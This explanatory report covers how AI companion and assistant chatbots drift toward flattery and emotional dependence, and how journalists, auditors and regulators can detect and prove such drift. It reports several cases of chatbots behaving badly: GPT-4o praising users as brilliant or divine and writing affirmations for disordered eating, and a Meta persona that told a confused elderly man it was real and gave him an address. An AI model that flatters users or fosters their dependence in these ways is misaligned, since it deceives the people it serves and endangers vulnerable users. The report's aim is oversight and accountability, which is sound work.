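# Outside checks on flattery and emotional dependence in AI companions and assistants

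## How companion and assistant products come to flatter their users

Companies sell chatbots to the public mainly as assistants or companions. Assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are general chatbots sold for tasks and answers. Companions, such as Replika, Character.AI and Talkie, are sold mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, writes that the two differ in their relationship with the user, because an assistant answers a question and the session closes, whereas a companion keeps up one character and remembers what the user has told it. In practice the distinction is less clear, because many people confide in assistants too.

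A company that sells AI companions or assistants can gain users and revenue when its product flatters people or makes them emotionally dependent, and it can move the product in that direction through updates that nobody outside the company hears about. Journalists, academic auditors, independent benchmark groups, consumer protection authorities and app stores might catch this. Outside checking involves four tasks: noticing that a product has changed, proving it, tracing the change to a company decision and forcing a correction. How far an outsider can get with any of these depends on how chatbots come to flatter people and how much of that process is visible from outside.

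### Users and revenue

Assistants have far more users than companion apps. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Doubao, the assistant of the Chinese company ByteDance, has over 200 million daily users, according to *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu. The same article puts Character.AI at about 12 million users in October 2026, and Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, at between 1 and 3 million a month.

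The small products can still earn more. In the first quarter of 2026, Maoxiang took in more money than any other generative AI app on China's iOS store, including Doubao. It sells a monthly subscription for 25 yuan, a virtual currency at 1 yuan per hundred units, and chapters that users pay to unlock. Huxiu mentions one user who spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. ChatGPT earns money from consumer subscriptions, business customers, fees from programmers and, since February 2026, advertising. Its advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion within 200 days, about 2.5 percent of the $40 billion annual rate that 정 (2026) gives for total revenue in *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파*. 정 also reports that OpenAI says advertisements do not affect the answers.

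Companion and assistant products earn money from subscriptions, which last until the user cancels, from advertising, which depends on visits, and from small purchases like Maoxiang's, which depend on involvement with a character. None of these charges for flattery directly, but all of them give a company reason to prefer the version of a chatbot that people return to. Time spent is less clearly valuable than it was for social media, because computing costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, by Huxiu's figures, and its computing bill had at one point reached $10 million a month. On paper, the ideal customer for a flat monthly fee is attached enough to keep paying but does not chat very much.

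### Sycophancy, dependence and ordinary kindness

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate its answers. Early research looked for agreement with explicit claims, such as a wrong statement about a country's capital. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) argues that this misses "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. For example, a user might write that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot might reply that they did what was right for them. A test that counted only agreement would score this flattering reply as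 independent because it contradicts the user.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warm tone separately from the effect of its agreement. Each of 804 participants read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and then read a chatbot's reply. The reply either sided with the narrator or did not, and was written either in a machine-like style or in the voice of a close friend. Siding with the narrator changed how participants judged the quarrel. The friendly style affected how they saw the chatbot but not how they judged the quarrel.

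A warm or polite reply can still tell users something they don't want to hear. Ordinary support acknowledges that someone is hurt or frightened without endorsing whatever they conclude from it. One practical way to distinguish these qualities from sycophancy is to change the facts while keeping the mood the same. A kind chatbot will respond gently to both a sound plan and a reckless one but assess them differently, while a sycophantic chatbot will approve of both.

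Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop. A person who talks to a chatbot after a bad day and then phones a friend is not dependent on it, but a person who has stopped phoning friends may be, even if the chatbot is candid. Dependence is much harder for outsiders to check for than sycophancy, because most of the evidence is in the user's life rather than in the transcript.

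### The routes to drift

Drift is a change over time, intended or not, in how a product treats its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a failed update, is the best public description of how it happens.

Training on user ratings is the most fundamental way these products come to flatter their users. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model responds.

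Giving users' predicted approval even a modest weight in training can lead a model to flatter, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks about a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the developer's main quality signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid reply scores higher. If thumbs-up receives 30 percent of the weight, the candid reply totals 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 and the flattering one 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The engineer who set the weight need not have intended this. Outsiders see only the finished answers unless the company chooses to describe its signals and weights.

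Companies also choose between finished versions by A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to two groups of users and compares what they do. Before a launch, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and "usage patterns". It does not say whether those patterns include retention, the share of users who come back, but retention is an obvious thing for a subscription business to measure. Experiments have found that people rate flattering answers more highly and say they would return for more. If that carries over to real use, a company that repeatedly keeps whichever version scores better will select for flattery, even when each single choice looks harmless. The test results stay in the company's records. Outsiders can notice at most that answers are inconsistent, because two investigators who type the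 same question on the same day may be talking to different versions.

Hidden instructions can make a model flatter its users sooner than retraining can. The company places a text called the system prompt ahead of each conversation to tell the model how to behave, and it can rewrite that text overnight. Outsiders sometimes obtain the wording, but they can easily miss it if they test the model through the API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model. The API leaves out the consumer app's settings, memory and safeguards, which the chat interface for ordinary users includes. A company can also change which model answers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had picked.

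Memory and personas shape how a chatbot responds to each user. A chatbot that remembers a user's beliefs and grievances has more to agree with. OpenAI observed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. A persona sets the manner of every reply. Personas are the core of companion products, and assistants have begun to offer similar options. ChatGPT now has a "Friendly" base style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. An investigator can see which personas a product offers, but a new test account has no history for the memory to draw on. If a chatbot grows more flattering to one person over six months, the evidence is in that person's chat records.

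### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, involved several of these routes to flattery. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For the next one, it combined candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

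OpenAI then reviewed the update. It reports that its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including those for behaviour. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, direct harm and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company was already researching emotional reliance. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

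Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced staff talk with the new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them indicated that this model's behaviour felt slightly off, while others worried more about its tone and style. Sycophancy was not on the list of things to look for. Management gave more weight to the model's favourable numbers than to these impressions and launched it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

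The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not announce it because it expected the difference to be subtle, but users noticed. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that they found ChatGPT agreeing with all kinds of prompts, including ones that called for pushback. In the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine, and asked when users would get an account of day-to-day changes. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, relays a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness for a user who asked for them while posing as someone with an eating disorder.

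OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations of the model's flattery. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which skewed the model towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found the post relatively thin. The second post, on 2 May, described the reward signal, the test results and the testers' doubts. In it, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavioural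 problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus.

The second post is limited evidence of what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal that held sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no measurements and did not promise any outside body access to the tests. Still, its explanation differed from what outsiders had suggested on their own. MacStories had pointed to a change in the system prompt, the part of the system outsiders had been able to read, as a possible cause. According to OpenAI, the fault lay in training, and it rewrote the prompt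 as an emergency repair.

People outside OpenAI can no longer reproduce the episode. OpenAI had offered programmers the version then in ChatGPT under a name that always pointed to the latest release, but removed that name in February 2026. Wu notes that the most recent unchanging copy of GPT-4o in the API dates from November 2024. Cheng and colleagues used that copy in their study, so their GPT-4o results describe the model before the update that caused the outcry.

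### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13 percent described dependence on it for work. One user, who had named a chatbot persona Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical customers.

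OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026. In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, which is probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The share among those who could choose it may have been higher, since OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers and did not say whether the 0.1 percent was a share of all users. Some users started building their own versions, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The petition *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers* argued that paying customers should choose their own model. The #keep4o movement (2026) wrote of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*.

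Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag, from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model then sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31 percent cited the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29 percent cited users' rights. Barely 2 percent of the readable posts were mainly about switching to something else.

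This suggests, but doesn't prove, that customers may not object to flattery. Wu has no category for flattery, and users praised warmth, understanding and familiarity, which are different from it. The version they mourned was also not the April 2025 one, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier. Even so, GPT-4o was known for what The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls its people-pleasing style. The two outcries are consistent if users dislike flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot but value a milder form that makes them feel understood. OpenAI responded to both, and says feedback from GPT-4o's defenders shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including the new warmth controls.

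### Whether competition corrects the drift

A company that makes its product worse loses customers to rivals only if those customers can tell and mind. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described a flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as a candid one, so people who want honest advice can't easily tell which product offers it. They also argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt a product and keep using it. A developer that curbs it alone takes a risk. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and GPT-5's launch set off the largest user backlash in ChatGPT's history up to then, although the sudden loss of choice between models also angered people.

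Concern for their reputations and fear of lawsuits may restrain companies. The April rollback supports this argument. OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well in its own A/B test, within days and without an order from any authority, and then published an account that criticised its own decisions. But the flattery in that case was crude and appeared suddenly, and it reached hundreds of millions of people who could compare their experiences. If a change of the same size were spread over a year of small updates, users would have much less to post about.

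Legal pressure falls hardest on companion products. Chinese rules forbid services that imitate people from inducing addiction or offering minors virtual intimate relationships, as Huxiu notes. In the United States, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports several lawsuits by families who claim that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI. The company's notice about the bankruptcy, the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the legal costs. The lawsuits also came after the alleged harm. Character.AI expected to complete a court-supervised sale by early December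 2026 or else wind the platform down. If it were sold, the new owner would have the same characters and the same need for paying users.

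## What an outsider must show, and how much evidence it takes

Competition, reputation and lawsuits correct drift only sometimes. When they don't, someone outside the company has to make a case, and the evidence they need depends on which of the four tasks they are attempting.

### What each task requires

An outsider can notice a change from a product's outputs alone. A few screenshots of a chatbot praising a foolish plan justify a closer look, since a false lead does little harm. Users noticed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o this way.

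To prove that a product has changed, an investigator gives it the same prompts before and after a suspected update, scores both sets of replies against the same written rubric, and tests whether chance could explain the difference. That may be enough for sycophancy, but showing emotional dependence also requires evidence about users, such as whether they see less of their friends or try and fail to use the product less.

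Tracing the change to a company decision nearly always requires internal documents. Retraining, a new system prompt and a switch of model can all produce the same flattering reply, so outsiders can only guess at the cause. Even a correct technical explanation doesn't show what managers knew. A company that released a flattering model by accident could have the same transcripts as one that released it because an A/B test showed better retention. The difference would be in their test reports and messages.

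Forcing a company to make a correction depends more on leverage than on evidence. The leverage may be a legal power, control over distribution, or publicity bad enough to drive customers away. After the company announces a fix, someone has to repeat the original measurement to find out whether it worked.

### The ladder of access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the kind of investigation possible depends first on what the investigator can access. Black-box access covers only a system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds records of the running product, such as logs and system prompts, and white-box access adds the model's internals and training data. The paper's typical black-box investigator is a regulator who investigates after the event. Most people who check chatbots from outside only ever have black-box access, so finer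 distinctions within that level are more useful here.

| Access, weakest first | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | Chat by hand and save the replies | Large numbers of repeats; which version answered |
| API | Send thousands of fixed prompts; rerun old versions while the company still offers them | The app's hidden instructions, memory and filters |
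| Test accounts | Play a teenager or a lonely adult in the real app, for weeks if necessary | How real users behave and how common a problem is |
| Donated chats | Read months of real conversations and survey the people who gave them | Users who don't volunteer |
| Company usage data | Count how often something happens across all users | Life outside the chat; the reasons for a change |
| Internal experiments and messages | See what the company tested, knew and chose | Effects the company never measured |

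The API ranks above the public app because it gives the investigator control, but its answers can differ from the app's. Test accounts rank above both because they let the investigator test the product people actually use.

Stronger evidence, such as a company's internal messages, does not replace weaker evidence, because those messages cannot document a harm that nobody at the company looked for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single actor has complete visibility, and that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in a company's controlled tests.

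Companies control access to most of the evidence an outsider would need. Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems often get only API access, at the developer's discretion, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) applies a rule from professional auditing that an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. Such an auditor may be able to confirm that a company has a policy against fostering dependence, but not that the policy works.

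A leak in November 2026 partly showed what the highest level of evidence looks like. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee had shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were requests for life advice, and OpenAI's own researchers warned in it that the chatbot's relationship advice can inflame emotions. Test accounts, however many, could not have produced that percentage or shown that the company knew of the problem.

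### How many conversations prove a change

Suppose an investigator marks each conversation as flattering or not. A standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of conversations needed in each period, before and after the change:

n per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the share of flattering conversations before the change and p2 is the share afterwards. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change of this size at 80 percent. The terms in square brackets reflect how much the two shares vary by chance between samples. The denominator is the difference squared, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations.

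For a rise from 20 to 25 percent, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475 and the squared difference is 0.0025. Since 2.8² is 7.84, n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 conversations per period. A small team can run that many through the API and score them with a model judge (a language model that scores conversations against a rubric). Typing the prompts into the app by hand would take weeks.

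The 1,090 conversations have to be independent of one another. Turns within one conversation are not, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input and it tends to continue in the same way. Once it has called a business plan brilliant, it will probably praise the next detail too. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between those turns. With 20 turns and a correlation of 0.3, both invented for illustration, the multiplier is 6.7, so 1,090 turns from about 55 conversations would provide roughly as much information as 160 independent observations. Conversations from a single test account have a similar problem, since they share a memory and perhaps one arm of an A/B test.

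OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) gives results from simulated conversations in which another model plays a difficult user. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. On emotional reliance, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users scored 96.1 percent, against 98.9 percent for the previous default model, so the share of messages that broke the policy more than tripled, from 1.1 to 3.9 percent. OpenAI called the two models largely comparable on these tests and reported a statistically significant decline only for self-harm. A gap of 2.8 points would be significant at the usual 5 percent level with about 240 independent observations per model, so OpenAI's test probably had fewer than that after accounting for clustering, or else used a stricter threshold. A result that is not significant may just mean that the sample was small. OpenAI added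 that it saw no increase in undesirable replies during "online experimentation", but it published no figures from it.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If an investigator tests an unchanged product every week at the 5 percent level, and the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent. Dividing the 5 percent by 52 would bring the yearly risk back down to about 5 percent, but the 1.96 in the formula would become 3.3 and the weekly sample would grow to about 2,400 conversations. Treating a weekly alarm as noticing a possible change, then collecting a fresh sample to prove it, requires fewer conversations. If the fresh sample must also trigger an alarm at the 5 percent level, the yearly risk of a false finding is about 12 percent.

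Companies have this problem too when they test many behaviours at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compared two models across several categories of disallowed content at the 10 percent significance level, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If each of ten independent categories had a 10 percent chance of a false positive, at least one would occur about 65 percent of the time.

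### OpenAI's figures on attachment and distress

Emotional dependence is much rarer than flattery, at least in the form that companies detect, so measuring it takes far larger samples. The main public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, though these groups overlap.

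OpenAI produced these estimates by searching real ChatGPT traffic using "taxonomies", detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like. The one for emotional reliance is meant to separate healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company called the results an initial analysis and acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it gave neither an error rate nor the number of conversations it had examined.

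If the share of attached users rose from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, an investigator would need about 110,000 users per period to detect it:

7.84 × [0.0015 × 0.9985 + 0.0020 × 0.9980] / 0.0005² ≈ 110,000

A rise of 0.05 percentage points would be 600,000 people among the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A study of a thousand users could not detect such a rise, because it would typically include one or two attached people before the change and two after it.

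A large sample would not remove errors in the detector. Suppose it wrongly flags one ordinary user in 2,000, and a revision to the taxonomy raises that to one in 1,000. The published rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points even though users' behavior had not changed. OpenAI warned that its tools would evolve and that later measurements might not be directly comparable.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15 percent estimate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) described new tests with simulated conversations but gave no new estimate of how many users were affected. OpenAI's reports on later models score the chatbot's replies, which does not show how many users are emotionally dependent. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built its emotional-reliance test around cases its models were getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent ordinary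 traffic. The October 2025 post also reported that an update had cut undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80 percent. That may well have helped people, but a user can stay attached to a chatbot even if all its replies comply with the policy.

The company can measure rare behaviour far more easily than anyone outside it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model. In the version used for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and used automatic labels to count violations. This also avoids the clustering problem, because each conversation supplies one reply. The company forecast that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. At the usual settings, the formula requires about 390,000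 conversations per model to detect a change that small.

Outsiders can imitate the method with public chats, but less accurately. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI could still use the WildChat forecasts to identify the better of two models more often than chance. But a rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent is a factor of only 1.33, which is smaller than the average error of either set of forecasts. PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI model behavior* quotes an OpenAI post saying that the method works best with representative data "which external evaluators often can’t access".

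### The missing baseline

All these calculations assume that somebody took measurements before the change. Later data alone can't show drift, however much there is, because a product that flatters users often today may always have done so. Outsiders can no longer take those earlier measurements for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI launched without testing for sycophancy.

Even company files may not contain an early baseline for emotional attachment. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT before it joined a team at M.I.T. to do so. The 0.15 percent figure is a single measurement, so it cannot show whether attachment rose or fell during 2025.

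Baselines can also go out of date. OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 system card that it had changed its simulation method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. Outsiders can guard against this by keeping the full text of old conversations, so they can score old and new replies with the same rubric and judge.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, could report that some protections had got worse, as well as that some were poor, because it had a baseline. The institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August. Even a sample of that size can miss smaller changes when it is split across many behaviours. If an investigator spread 4,000 prompts evenly over ten behaviours and two periods, each behaviour would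 have 200 prompts per period, enough to detect a rise in its rate from 20 percent to about 32 percent, but not to 25 percent.

Some of the institute's findings needed no baseline. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent and discussed harming herself for 15 minutes. OpenAI had promised alerts for parents, but none came. An outsider can show with a single test that a company has broken a specific promise. Few companies have made promises about flattery that are as easy to test.

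The teen mode was also a public launch. For updates that a company does not announce, an outsider can have a baseline only by measuring continuously. At 1,090 conversations a week, this takes about 57,000 conversations a year for one behaviour in one product.

### Grief, role-play and loneliness

Even a large sample with a good baseline proves little if the investigator counts the wrong thing. For example, a rubric that equates warmth with flattery would count a tender reply to a user whose mother has died as sycophancy, even though the reply endorses no doubtful claim. To test for sycophancy, the investigator can have the user add that they now intend to cut off their brother over the funeral arrangements. The chatbot can still be kind by staying tender and asking about the brother, but it is being sycophantic if it applauds the decision without knowing anything about the quarrel.

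This distinction matters whenever a company changes a product's tone. When OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in November 2025, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that the change could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. A test that scored only warmth would have correctly shown drift, but to show drift towards sycophancy, an investigator has to score warmth and unwarranted agreement separately. People will still disagree about borderline replies. The clinicians who rated sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The same judges should therefore score replies from both periods, without knowing which period each reply comes from.

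Romantic role-play is harder to judge because the user asked for affection. If an adult on a companion product sets up a story in which a character adores them, the character's compliments are part of the fiction. An investigator can learn more by having the user step out of the story to ask for real advice, say goodnight, or mention cancelling the subscription, and then checking whether the character uses the romance to keep them there. Drift would show up as a rise in the share of such moments when the character pleads or sulks, or in the share of ordinary chats that it turns romantic unprompted.

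Whether a transcript shows a failure can depend on the user's age. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to engage in romantic role-play with users the company believes are under 18, so a scene that is acceptable for an adult is a failure for a 15-year-old. An investigator who uses only the API may never trigger age-based safeguards, and one who reads donated chats has to know how old the donor was and how old the company thought they were.

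When a heavy user was already lonely, it is hard to show that the chatbot made the loneliness worse. The New York Times reports that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and M.I.T., those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more, and a divorce or a lost job could cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right from a single week of chat records.

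An investigator would need to know how lonely users were at the start and follow them over time. To test a particular update, the investigator could compare users who received it with equally lonely users who did not, and see whose contact with friends fell further. The company can do this well because an A/B test assigns versions at random. Outsiders have to find a comparable group, perhaps users of a rival product that did not change, and those users may differ in other ways. The company could still be at fault if a user was lonely beforehand, because an update can make existing isolation worse. An A/B test could show this too if the company asked users about their lives as well as counting their visits.

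## What journalists can find, and from whom

Companies rarely publish their internal experiments and messages, so the public mostly sees them after an employee or a court releases them. Reporters who cover chatbots work much as the *Wall Street Journal* did in 2021 for the Facebook Files, a series based on leaked internal documents about Facebook and Instagram.

### The Facebook Files

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left Facebook in May 2021. Employees shared and discussed their research on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. According to The Washington Post's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*, she photographed the posts with her phone because downloads or screenshots were more likely to arouse suspicion. In CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she says she wanted to take enough "that no one can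 question that this is real". According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, she contacted a lawyer before giving the documents to the *Journal*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Congress.

*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) counted 19 internal studies of teenagers' health among the disclosures. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 14 September 2021) described what the researchers had told their colleagues. The researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram. A research manager wrote that teenagers often felt "addicted" and unable to stop, even though they knew what they saw was bad for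 them.

Facebook disputed this reading. Its head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), wrote in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who had already reported body image problems. Of those girls, 22 percent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers, and it did not measure cause and effect.

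Outside researchers had similar doubts. NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) reports that the body image figure came from 150 respondents and the figures on suicidal thoughts from 16. Those 16 were about 0.6 percent of the 2,605 teenagers Facebook had surveyed. Psychologist Candice Odgers told NPR that most teenagers will say their phones harm them if asked, but that studies using objective measures find little or no connection. The *Journal* had mentioned that its figures described narrower groups, but many people who repeated the figures left that out.

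The slides were therefore weak evidence that Instagram harmed teenagers, but much better evidence of what Facebook knew. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited it. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. When two senators asked for the internal studies that August, Facebook sent a six-page letter that did not include them. Nobody could have discovered any of this by using test accounts on Instagram.

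The documents also showed that the prospect of bad press can lead a company to release a fix that had not worked in its own tests. In an experiment called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the number of "likes" on posts and found no improvement in users' well-being. It released the feature as an option anyway in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

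Facebook paused its plans for an Instagram for children under 13 within weeks of the first articles, as reported in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook Files investigation uncovers company research identifying platforms' harms*. The legal consequences took longer. Dozens of lawsuits drew on the leak, according to Context's *How leaked Facebook documents propelled social media lawsuits*. In March 2026, four and a half years after the *Journal*'s story, a New Mexico jury found that the company had hidden what it knew about harms to children, as reported in AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

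### How reporters check their sources

Reporters on chatbots use five main kinds of source. Each needs different checks and helps with different tasks.

| Source | How a reporter can check it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Users and families | Read the whole chat on the user's own device; compare it with medical, police or death records | Noticing a problem |
| Leaked documents | Ask the company to confirm them; compare them with other documents and with what staff remember | Tracing a behaviour to a decision |
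| Current and former employees | Find several people with direct knowledge and interview them separately | Tracing, especially where nobody wrote the reasons down |
| Court files | Separate the exhibits from the allegations, and read the company's answer | Tracing; sometimes proving |
| Test accounts | Save every chat and repeat the test on fresh accounts | Noticing, and proving that a behaviour exists on a given day |

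None of these proves that a product has changed unless the reporter also has a baseline. Journalists cannot order a correction, but they can embarrass a company into making one. That pressure can begin before the story appears, because reporters normally send the company their findings and ask for comment.

### Meta's chatbot rules and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Reuters used all of these sources except court files in two stories about Meta, Facebook's parent company, published on 14 August 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both stories among the work that won a prize in 2026.

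Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey who had had a stroke and recently become confused. On Facebook Messenger he began chatting with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. The chatbot flirted with him, told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. On 25 March 2025 he set off to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. His family found the messages on his phone and gave Reuters the transcript, which is about a thousand words long. In it, he never asked for romantic role-play.

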